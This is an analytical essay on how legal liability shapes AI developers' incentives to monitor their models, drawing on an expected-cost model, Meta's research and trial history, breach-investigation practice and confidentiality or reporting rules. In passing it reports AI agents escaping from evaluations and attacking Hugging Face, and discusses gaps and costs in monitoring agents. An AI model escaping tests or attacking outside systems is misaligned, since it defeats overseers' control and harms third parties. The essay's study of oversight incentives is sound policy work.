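The following example uses invented numbers. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance (q) that its chatbot has a particular fault. If nobody fixes the fault, it has a 30% chance (p) of causing serious harm, which would cost the developer $100 million in liability (L).

Monitoring costs $1 million (m) and always finds the fault if there is one. The developer then spends $5 million (f) on a fix that lowers the chance of harm to 10% (p1). If the harm happens anyway, the records prove that the developer knew about the fault, and its liability is multiplied by k.

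Without monitoring, the developer's expected cost is qpL, or $6 million. With monitoring, it is m + q(f + p1kL), which comes to $2 million plus another $2 million for each unit of k. Monitoring therefore pays if:

q(pL − f − p1kL) > m

| Situation | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does monitoring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records don't affect liability (k = 1) | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |
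| Records double liability (k = 2) | $6 million | $6 million | It breaks even |
| Records multiply liability by 2.5 (k = 2.5) | $6 million | $7 million | No |
| k = 2.5, and courts raise liability for unmonitored harm by half | $9 million | $7 million | Yes |

The difficulty of proof that Wagner describes can push k above 1, and so discourage monitoring, even if courts never award extra damages for knowledge. Suppose the harm is worth $250 million in damages, but victims can prove their case only 40% of the time without the developer's records. The developer's expected liability is then $100 million. If the records would guarantee that the victims win, it rises to $250 million, so k is 2.5.

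But k could also be below 1. A developer that found a fault and promptly tried to fix it may look more careful than one that never checked, and a court might find that the first developer wasn't negligent.

Whether monitoring pays depends just as much on how well the fix works. If the fix removed the danger completely, monitoring would pay at any value of k, because there would be no harm to sue over. If it lowered the chance of harm only to 20%, monitoring would stop paying as soon as k rose above 1. Fixes for AI agents can fail quickly, as OpenAI's rebuilt server did in July 2026.

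Harsher penalties can also backfire in this model. Because the fix divides the chance of harm by three, raising L encourages monitoring if k is below 3 and discourages it if k is above 3. At k = 2.5, doubling L to $200 million eliminates the $1 million loss from monitoring. At k = 4, the same increase raises the loss from $4 million to $6 million. The critics Coffee describes would be right only in the second case.

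Once the developer has found the fault, a high k gives it more reason to act. At k = 2.5, leaving a known fault alone would cost $75 million on average, while fixing it would cost $30 million, including the remaining liability. The same penalty can therefore discourage a company from looking for faults and push it to fix the ones it finds. A court could avoid discouraging the search by applying the multiplier only to companies that knew about a fault and didn't try to fix it.

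### What the company should have known

The last row of the table shows how constructive knowledge can restore the incentive to monitor. A company saves less by not monitoring if courts hold it responsible for what it should have found. In the model, raising liability for unmonitored harm by 50% makes monitoring worthwhile until k reaches 3.5.

The laws that apply to AI developers differ widely on this point.

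| Rule | Can the developer avoid liability by not looking? |
|---|---|
| The FTC's reasonable-basis rule | No, because making an objective claim without evidence breaks the rule |
| Section 11, for a company listing its shares | No, the company is liable whatever it knew |
| The duty to warn after a sale, in states that have one | Only if it had no reason to know of the risk |
| SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Only if making the statement without checking was reasonable |
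| Rule 10b-5 on securities fraud | Often, unless investors can prove recklessness |
| New York's and Illinois's 72-hour incident reports | Probably, as long as nobody at the company has learned the facts |

Even where the law requires actual knowledge, a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact can still be liable. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it had believed the fact was very probably true and had deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who cancels a study after an engineer warns that it will probably find a serious fault would risk being treated the same way, but a manager who never thought of commissioning a study would not.

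Constructive knowledge encourages monitoring only if courts apply it often enough. In the model with k = 2.5, courts would have to raise liability in more than a third of the cases where a developer hadn't monitored. Victims would need to show that reasonable monitoring would have found the fault, which is difficult if the developer kept no logs. Competitors' published descriptions of their monitoring might help, because a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer didn't do the same.

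The standard also has to be reasonably clear. If courts can always say after an accident that a developer should have checked more, a developer that examines 60% of its traffic may face liability for the 40% it didn't examine as well as for anything its records show. Wagner made a similar point about testing that falls slightly short. Wagner's later paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), proposes liability rules that would require companies to investigate rigorously what they have chosen not to know about the widespread harms they may cause.

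### Keeping the records and changing the statement

A company that worries about contradicting itself can also keep monitoring but make vaguer public statements. It might replace "our chatbot gives unsafe medical advice in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 conversations" with "we work hard to make our chatbot safe", which almost no failure rate in its logs would disprove.

Suppose k is 2.5 in the model only because the records contradict a precise public claim. If the claim were vaguer, the records would still show that the developer knew about the fault, but k would be 1.5.

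| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Makes a precise claim and monitors | $7 million |
| Makes a precise claim and doesn't monitor | $6 million |
| Makes a vague claim and monitors | $5 million |

The developer's cheapest choice is now to monitor and make a vague claim, unless the precise claim would add at least $1 million in profit. If courts raised liability for unmonitored harm by half, the second row would rise to $9 million, but the vague claim would still cost $2 million less than the precise one. Constructive knowledge can therefore lead a company to monitor without disclosing what it finds.

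Users are probably safer with a developer that monitors its system but makes only vague public claims than with one that makes a precise claim and never checks it, because the first fixes some of its faults. But outsiders can't test vague claims against the company's records, and a customer choosing between two chatbots can't tell which is safer if both developers say only that they work hard on safety.

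Customers can push developers to be less vague. Business customers may insist on figures before they sign a contract, and Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that customers will treat silence as a bad sign. But that pressure is limited if customers can't tell whether a vague company is hiding a bad figure or doesn't have one.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes a related effect in finance, using a model of companies that risk lawsuits if they withhold bad news from investors. In the model, this risk also leads companies to announce less good news. Investors expect a company to reveal its problems, so its silence reassures them and it has less need to announce good results. The model covers whether companies disclose information, not how precisely they do so, but it also suggests that a stricter law can reduce the number of favourable figures companies publish.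 Marinovic and Varas nevertheless think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the commercial value of monitoring. The same logs help a developer find bugs, stop customers from abusing its service and learn which features people use. At k = 2.5, monitoring costs the developer only $1 million more than not monitoring, so $1 million of other benefits would make up the difference. Fear of liability is therefore unlikely to make a large developer switch off its logs. It could more easily discourage a particular study, such as measuring how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, or lead staff to avoid writing down their conclusions.

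Concern for its reputation could make a company more or less willing to monitor. Monitoring records can embarrass the company if they become public, but so can learning about its own failure from someone else. Hiding the records is also risky. Cruise lost its permits after doing so.

The model also treats the company as one decision-maker, but engineers may want to investigate a fault that their managers would rather ignore, and they may resign or report the company if it stops them. Wagner cites research suggesting that a manager who puts off a costly safety decision may have moved to another job by the time the harm appears. Coffee describes managers as the group that corporate penalties deter least, although they are the best placed to monitor and change a company's behaviour. A large L may therefore have little influence on whoever decides whether to fund a study.

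Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may prefer not to investigate even if investigating is free. An uninformed company can buy insurance at a price based on average risk, but if it investigates, it may discover that it is dangerous and have to pay more. It has to weigh that possibility against the accidents it could prevent by investigating. Insurers can raise the price after a claim, so insurance doesn't remove the incentive completely.

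Insurers could instead give developers a financial reason to monitor their systems. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers ask about an AI system's safeguards, require tests of its performance and use the results to set prices. A developer that refused to investigate its system would then pay more or go without cover. Most of the risk from AI agents now falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, according to Trout and colleagues, though some insurers have begun to exclude it. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for any harm itself, which is closer to the situation Shavell studied and gives it more reason to find out what its models are doing.

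## Evidence on whether companies avoid finding out

If the economic models are right, fear of liability is more likely to stop a particular study than to make a large company switch off its logs. Testing this requires knowing what managers said when they made such decisions, which companies seldom publish. The fullest evidence comes from a social media company, Meta, because lawsuits have made many of its internal messages public.

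### Zuckerberg's email about Apple

In 2021 Frances Haugen, an employee of Meta (then called Facebook), gave internal research to the Wall Street Journal. On 14 September the newspaper reported that 32% of teenage girls in the research said Instagram made them feel worse when they already disliked their bodies. The next day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed senior colleagues that he was considering whether to change how the company researched social issues.

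Zuckerberg's email became public in February 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The Verge described it in an article that the blog Digitpatrox republished as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding learning about its problems. He complained that Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than its rivals and got more criticism for it, because the reports made the problem look worse on its platforms.

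Apple was a poor comparison. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple doesn't run a social network and that its iMessage service is encrypted. Apple therefore has less to study and less access to what its users write.

Two executives, Javier Olivan and David Ginsberg, argued for continuing. Olivan called trying to understand these issues "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting the work to areas where Meta could already see a clear correlation between using its products and a particular problem. Ginsberg largely agreed. But a company often can't know whether such a correlation exists until somebody has looked for it.

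A few days later Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on platform safety, set out a range of options. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics and control who could see their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when Meta needed a study. The executives chose to centralise the teams. Meta announced the change before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, because he worried that a later announcement would make it look as though he had been hiding something.

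Meta's leaders considered giving up this research but decided against it. Zuckerberg wrote mostly about leaks and bad press rather than lawsuits, although he put "privileged and confidential" in the subject line. Meta told The Verge that it was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and that it still used the findings to improve its products. But even if the research continues, restricting access means fewer employees learn about a problem they could help fix.

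### Project Mercury

Meta had stopped one study before Haugen's disclosures. In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, its researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

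Lawyers for US school districts allege that Meta ended the study because of its result and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The lawyers quote a researcher who insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee who worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies' behaviour. The documents weren't public when the lawyers made these allegations.

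Meta's objection has some merit. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. But a company that suspects this can design a better study. It could ask one group to give up Facebook and another to give up a different app with an equally bad reputation, then compare them. If Meta planned such a study and dropped it for technical reasons, there should be records of that. If nobody proposed one, the plaintiffs' explanation becomes more likely.

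*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reported a similar result. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found small improvements in their well-being. Because outsiders could study the question without Meta's help, Meta had less to gain by not knowing the answer.

The plaintiffs also say that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury wouldn't have answered that question unless it included enough teenage girls, but it suggests that Meta could have run a study to answer it.

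### Questions that researchers say they couldn't ask

The most direct allegations that Meta avoided learning about harm come from six current and former researchers. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, worked at the company from 2018 to 2024 and led research on the safety of its virtual reality headsets. In one of his surveys, 44% of users reported harm, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. Women were about twice as likely as men to say the harm had caused them anxiety or stress.

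In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that after these studies, Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. If that is true, it might not have protected Meta in court, since judges can treat a company that deliberately avoids confirming a fact as though it knew the fact.

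Sattizahn says these controls followed Haugen's disclosures. In written answers to senators (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025), he added that lawyers had told him to change studies so they would collect "less incriminating data". The news report *Former Meta researchers* says the six accuse Meta's lawyers of trying to "establish plausible deniability" about the harm its headsets caused.

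Meta has answered the main points:

- It said there was nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers, according to the written answers of Savage (2025), another former Meta researcher.
- It said its lawyers couldn't approve or reject projects and never edited results.
- It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality platforms since 2022.
- It said privacy law required it to delete data that it had collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

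The 180 studies show that Meta kept investigating, but not whether its lawyers removed particular questions. Sattizahn says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the studies under the restrictions they object to. The claim that lawyers never edited results is harder to accept now that a judge has opened a 2023 chat in which staff discussed figures that lawyers had cut from a presentation, though cutting a figure from a slide doesn't necessarily change the study behind it.

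In interviews in Germany, Sattizahn's team heard that children had received demands for sex acts and nude photographs. He says Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta's description of privacy law may be right in general, but Sattizahn says it doesn't apply here because the child's mother had agreed to the interview and the team recorded nothing that could identify the child. The consent form and interview notes, if they survive, could settle that point. Comparing the headset questionnaires from before and after legal review would show whether the questions about psychological harm were removed, though not why.

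Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made a similar accusation in August 2026, when he told jurors that the company had taken a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to users under 13, according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). The federal children's privacy act gives companies a reason not to ask, because it applies to a general-audience service only when the operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The act also makes asking harder, because it restricts collecting personal data from young children, even to check their age.

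### The verdicts against Meta

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta within days of each other. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had built addictive features that harmed a young woman.

| 2026 | Decision or settlement | Amount | Meta's response |
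|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico jury verdict | $375 million | Continued to a second phase before a judge |
| March | Los Angeles jury verdict against Meta and Google | $6 million | Said it would appeal, as did Google |
| August | New Mexico judge's ruling in the second phase | $567 million | Said it would appeal |
| August | Settlement with 47 states over harm to teenagers | Up to $17.1 billion | Agreed to pay and to add safety features |
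| October | Penalty over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal | $25 billion | Said it expected to win on appeal |

Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) gives the Los Angeles total. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported $3 million, probably because it left out punitive damages. Education Week reports that the New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, along with warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the upper limit of the states' settlement. That is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay reported for the Associated Press as $201 billion.

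Internal research was central to both March trials. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in each, said the findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. New Mexico had argued that Meta could have corrected its misleading claims by disclosing the harms it had found. On this view, the research hurt Meta because the company kept making claims that the research contradicted. Meta could have avoided this by publishing the findings, dropping the claims, or not doing the research.

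A lawsuit by Tennessee raised the same question that summer. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that the state's attorney general told a jury that employees had learned of the dangers from Meta's research but that the public "warning never came". A senior Meta data analyst testified that the company shouldn't publish its user research because Haugen's leak had shown him that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He was defending the secrecy that the state complained about, which is different from doing less research.

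The Los Angeles verdict counts against Zuckerberg's theory that studying less keeps a company out of trouble, because the jury also held Google liable and he had singled out YouTube for ignoring its problems. But the school districts' lawyers made much more detailed allegations against Meta than against Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Meta's larger body of research is one plausible reason.

AI developers may be more exposed to lawsuits than social networks were. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that a 1996 law, Section 230, protected social networks for years from lawsuits over what their users posted. Legal experts say the law doesn't cover AI companies, because their models create the content. Olson expects records of internal warnings and tests to shape verdicts against AI companies too.

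### What lawyers tell cybersecurity investigators

Meta is one company with unusually public problems, so its history can't show how common this behaviour is. The closest systematic evidence concerns data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They also studied documents such as law firms' memos.

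A company that has suffered a breach often calls a law firm first, and the law firm hires the technical investigators in the hope that attorney-client privilege will cover their work. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend ways to improve the company's security. Lawyers also restricted direct contact between the investigators and the company, and limited which of the company's staff could see the conclusions.

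*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 69 interviews and an online workshop where experts checked the findings, found that lawyers often advised investigators not to write down the steps needed to fix a problem, or not to produce a formal report at all. Lawyers have a reason to give this advice, because courts have made companies hand over such reports, including Capital One's report on its breach.

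The companies in these studies did investigate. An investigator might still have told the security team by phone how the attackers got in, but a spoken explanation is easily lost when staff leave, and it doesn't reach other companies with the same weakness. An AI developer that explained an agent's escape only in conversation could fix one server and have another team repeat the mistake a month later.

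Interviews are good evidence that a practice exists and of why people follow it. They can't show what share of investigations end without a report, and the people who agree to talk may be the ones most bothered by the practice. Breach investigations also differ from routine monitoring because a company investigating a breach usually already expects lawsuits. A developer counting its chatbot's errors has less reason to involve a lawyer.

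Insurers could instead give companies a reason to investigate. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. A company would then have to weigh the risk of creating a damaging document against the risk that its insurer won't pay.

### Whether AI developers are doing the same

After the March verdicts, several publications warned that AI companies might become less willing to study the harm their products cause. The warning comes from Jonathan Vanian's CNBC report of 29 March 2026. Currier (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, reproduces the report's opening, which says the losses show how "the researchers' work can become a liability". The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarises the report and links to it.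 TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* covers the same material and cites Boland's view that Meta's research teams no longer have the freedom they once had.

These articles shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. Boland left Facebook in 2020, so he was judging the later changes from outside, and he was talking about Meta's social research. The claim about AI companies is a reasonable prediction, but nobody could have confirmed it within days of the verdicts.

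None of the lawsuits, whistleblower accounts or outside reviews described so far shows an AI developer cutting its monitoring for fear of being sued. The closest evidence is the declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who says the company's leaders used disappearing messages for sensitive business. That would be evidence that they avoided keeping records, not that they avoided finding things out, and the messages he describes were about finances and competition rather than safety.

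This absence doesn't prove much yet. Legal advice to drop a study would normally be privileged, and the public waited more than four years to read Zuckerberg's email. Most lawsuits against AI developers are much newer than that. A survey could produce evidence sooner if it let safety staff at several companies say anonymously whether a lawyer had ever stopped them from measuring something or writing something down.

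Some of what developers have done is hard to reconcile with a general policy of not looking:

- In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. Plaintiffs can now cite that figure to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger.
- In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own transcripts and announced the security incidents it found, including one that its first search had missed.
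- After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents. By then it had every reason to expect lawsuits, and the new monitoring would create more records for plaintiffs to request.

Meta restricted access to its research after Haugen's leak, whereas OpenAI monitored its agents more closely after the break-in. The companies may have responded in opposite ways because they were embarrassed by different things. The leak made Meta's research look like the source of its trouble. OpenAI was embarrassed because another company had noticed the attack first, and more monitoring was the obvious answer to that criticism.

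Monitoring agents also protects the developer, because an agent that escapes can damage the developer's systems. But a study of whether a chatbot gradually makes lonely people lonelier mainly helps users, and the result could support thousands of lawsuits. OpenAI's new agent monitoring is therefore weak evidence of whether it, or any other developer, would fund such a study.

### Other reasons for thin monitoring

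Monitoring costs money because the monitor is often a large model that has to read another model's output. If reading a session costs a tenth as much as producing it, monitoring every session adds 10% to the bill, while monitoring one in 500 adds only 0.02%. Anthropic's coverage figures are consistent with cost being the reason for limited monitoring, since one of its monitors examined a far larger share of its common coding agents' actions than of other internal traffic. A company trying to avoid damaging evidence would be unlikely to focus on the agents most likely to produce it.

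Privacy explains some gaps, since a developer can't review old conversations from customers with zero-retention contracts, and some users object to any human reading their chats. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic paid so little attention to their own evaluations, which contained no customer conversations.

In OpenAI's case, the desire to move quickly may be a better explanation than fear of lawsuits. If the account in the House Democrats' letter is right, executives knew from two employees' warnings that monitoring during tests was weak, and accepted the risk for commercial reasons. A court might still judge that decision as harshly as one made out of fear of lawsuits.

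Other gaps look like mistakes, such as the setting that stopped Anthropic from logging flags on its contractors' chats. Nothing Anthropic has disclosed suggests that this gap was deliberate. Anthropic also kept the raw transcripts, which a company trying to avoid evidence would have had little reason to do.

Several of these motives can operate at once, and managers may cite the most respectable one. One way to separate them is to compare measurements that cost about the same but carry different legal risks. OpenAI has published how often its models deceive users in real traffic, including rates for individual categories of deception. For replies about suicide and self-harm, which have already led to lawsuits, it published the size of an improvement but not the rate before or after. It needed both rates to calculate the improvement, so in this case it had the numbers and did not publish them.

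## Rules that could make monitoring safer for the company that does it

A developer that measures how its chatbot answers suicidal users may create evidence that can be used to sue it. Lawmakers have tried to address the same problem for hospitals, factories and airlines. Some rules keep a company's internal reviews confidential or reduce the penalty for faults it reports. Others require monitoring, or put a company at a disadvantage in court if it has no records.

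### Confidential analysis in hospitals and factories

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals study their mistakes without having to give the results to people who sue them. After a drug overdose, for example, a hospital can write an analysis and send it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that works with several healthcare providers. The Act makes that analysis privileged, so plaintiffs and regulators normally cannot obtain it.

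The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or any other original record, and a hospital can't protect an existing document by sending the organisation a copy. The hospital must still make any reports it owes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A judge can release an analysis for a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may not punish employees who report problems in good faith.

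An injured patient can therefore still get the chart, question the nurses and hire an expert. But the patient loses the hospital's own account of what went wrong, which might have persuaded a jury more than any expert could.

A federal inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of US hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. Their approval doesn't show that the arrangement prevents injuries. The main weakness is that hospitals can try to claim the privilege for ordinary records. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege didn't cover reports of medical errors that state law already required hospitals to keep.

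State environmental audit laws protect companies that check whether they are obeying pollution rules. Some make the audit report privileged, some give immunity from fines for violations the company reports, and many do both. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) counts 27 states that have enacted such laws since 1993. Four others passed one and later repealed it or let it expire.

These privileges may offer little protection in federal court. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas refused to apply the state's privilege to a company's emissions tests in a Clean Air Act lawsuit, according to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*. An AI developer sued in many courts would have the same difficulty with a privilege that only one state recognised.

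### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposes audit privileges and offers smaller fines instead. Its 1995 Audit Policy divides a fine into the money a company gained by breaking the rule and a punitive amount. The EPA waives the whole punitive amount if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. It waives 75% of that amount if the company found the violation some other way. The company still pays back what it gained, so it can't profit by breaking a rule and then reporting it.

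The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists further conditions. For example, the company must report the violation before anyone announces an inspection or gives notice of a lawsuit.

Thousands of facilities have used the policy, mostly to disclose minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 cases from 1994 to 1999 containing about 3,400 violations. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of them, compared with 17% of the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify the authorities about batteries at 229 sites. An AI developer under a similar policy might promptly disclose that it published a transparency report late, but not that an agent escaped from a test.

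Companies may admit small faults partly because doing so reduces scrutiny. In Stafford's data on hazardous-waste facilities, a typical facility had a 1.87% chance of being inspected the next year, which fell to 0.04% if it had disclosed a violation. The EPA may be right to trust these facilities, since *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that facilities that disclosed violations complied better afterwards. But according to strategy+business, a later version of the study found that self-policing was unlikely to help companies with poor records.

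Aviation protects people who report safety problems. Pilots and others can send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who used it explains in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* that NASA has no power to punish anyone, and that people who file promptly get limited immunity for inadvertent violations. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty except in cases of deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

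The system has received more than a million reports without revealing a reporter's identity, according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a company newsletter. Trout and colleagues call it highly effective at improving safety. But Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure its effectiveness. The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but weaker evidence of how many accidents it has prevented.

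### Whether the environmental laws changed behaviour

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of 988 manufacturing facilities. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*..., report almost no difference between states with and without special rules.

| Rules in the facility's state | Audited four years earlier | Audited when surveyed | Had disclosed a violation, among those auditing |
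|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Official policy, but no law | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

Auditing grew by four percentage points in states with a law and by seven in states with neither, but the differences were not statistically significant. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the laws and paid for the survey, although it didn't design the questions. Only 41% of the facilities approached took part. Most facilities already audited, so the survey provides little evidence about whether the laws led them to look harder or record more.

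Later studies measured the effects of privilege and immunity separately. Stafford estimated that a typical hazardous-waste facility had a 0.02% chance of disclosing a violation in a year. Immunity roughly doubled that chance, while privilege had no significant effect. *Turning Themselves In*, by Short and Toffel, likewise found some evidence that immunity increased disclosure and none that privilege did.

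Privilege might still lead companies to find and fix faults without telling anyone. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) compared toxic pollution across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, but that sweeping immunity increased it, which they attribute to companies having less reason to prevent violations. This suggests that privilege could make AI models safer without making developers' public statements more accurate.

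The threat of inspection had a clearer effect on disclosure. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they reported and warning that it would inspect mills the following year. Twelve disclosed violations. Short and Toffel also found that recently inspected facilities were more likely to report their own violations. AI developers face no comparable inspections in the US, so an offer of lower penalties alone would probably lead to fewer reports.

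Hester cautions that comprehensive data on whether such privileges encourage good behaviour don't exist, and proposes running an experiment to find out.

### Repairs made after an accident

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already gives some protection to a company that fixes a fault after someone is injured. The injured person can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, that its product was defective or that it should have given a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a fault for fear that the repair would be treated as an admission. A court can still admit the repair as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies that.

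The rule has three gaps that matter for AI:

- It keeps repairs out of a trial but doesn't keep them out of discovery, and federal courts generally don't extend it to the investigation that led to the repair.
- It covers only repairs made after the injury in question. If OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the families probably couldn't use that change to prove negligence. They could use any change it made before the shooting.
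- State rules differ. California's courts, where Adam Raine's parents sued, don't apply the state's version to strict product liability claims.

Developers update their models so often that many fixes will come after one person's injury and before another's. The second person could use the fix as evidence that the developer already knew about the danger.

### A duty to look

Drug and medical-device companies can't lawfully ignore complaints about their products. The FDA requires drug makers to review reports of side effects promptly and to send serious, unexpected ones to the agency within 15 days. Device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A report doesn't count as an admission that the product was at fault.

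This kind of surveillance can work quickly. The FDA licensed a rotavirus vaccine called RotaShield in August 1998. By July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it that October.

But even a strict duty misses whatever nobody reports. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median underreporting rate of 94%. Much of the underreporting was by doctors, who often have no legal duty to report. A developer has an advantage because it can search conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

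For AI, the greater risk is that a company technically complies with the duty but monitors the wrong things. OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026 would have satisfied a law requiring developers to monitor 99% of coding sessions, but it largely left out the evaluations from which its agents later attacked Hugging Face. A better rule would require developers to monitor every use in which a model could cause serious harm, and would let a regulator test whether the monitor works.

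### Missing records

Under US employment law, a company's failure to keep records can make claims against it easier to prove. Employers must record the hours of workers entitled to overtime. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that if an employer hasn't kept proper records, workers need only enough evidence to support a reasonable estimate of their unpaid hours. The employer must then prove the exact figure or show why the estimate is unreasonable.

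The court applied this rule in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant had no records of the time they spent putting on protective gear, so an expert filmed a sample of them and calculated averages. The court let the workers rely on those averages. People harmed by a chatbot could similarly test a copy of the model to estimate how often it gave dangerous answers, but only if the developer had kept that version.

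In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell propose that courts presume certain AI systems in critical areas malfunctioned unless the company proves otherwise. This goes further than the EU's presumption against companies that defy a disclosure order, which wouldn't apply merely because records were missing.

A presumption gives companies a reason to keep records but no reason to read them. It could also penalize a developer for deleting conversations at a customer's request, or encourage it to store far more private chats than it needs. And it might make a developer pay for harm that its model didn't cause.

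### What each rule would protect in an AI case

The June report on the medical chatbot in the earlier example would probably not qualify for a privilege like the hospitals', because the monitoring team wrote it for ordinary business reasons. A later study of why the failure rate doubled could qualify if the team wrote it for an outside safety organisation.

| Rule | Raw logs | The developer's analysis | The developer itself | What an injured user loses |
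|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege like the hospitals' | Open to discovery | Confidential | Still liable | The developer's explanation of the fault |
| Broad audit privilege | Possibly confidential, if they form part of the audit | Confidential | Still liable | Possibly the proof itself |
| Reduced government penalties | Open to discovery | Open to discovery | Smaller fines | Nothing directly |
| Duty to monitor | The developer must create them | Open to discovery | Fines if it doesn't look | Nothing |
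| Presumption when records are missing | The developer has a reason to keep them | Open to discovery | More liable without records | Nothing |

A privilege like the one hospitals have would work less well for AI developers because hospitals must usually keep a patient's chart for years, while developers often delete their logs within weeks. If a developer lawfully deleted the conversations and kept only a privileged study of them, an injured user could have nothing to give an expert.

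### Confidential reporting for AI incidents

Several groups want an AI version of aviation's system. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary federal hub for incident reports. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes letting contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The group argues that existing databases mostly collect incidents already in the news because they can't legally guarantee confidentiality.

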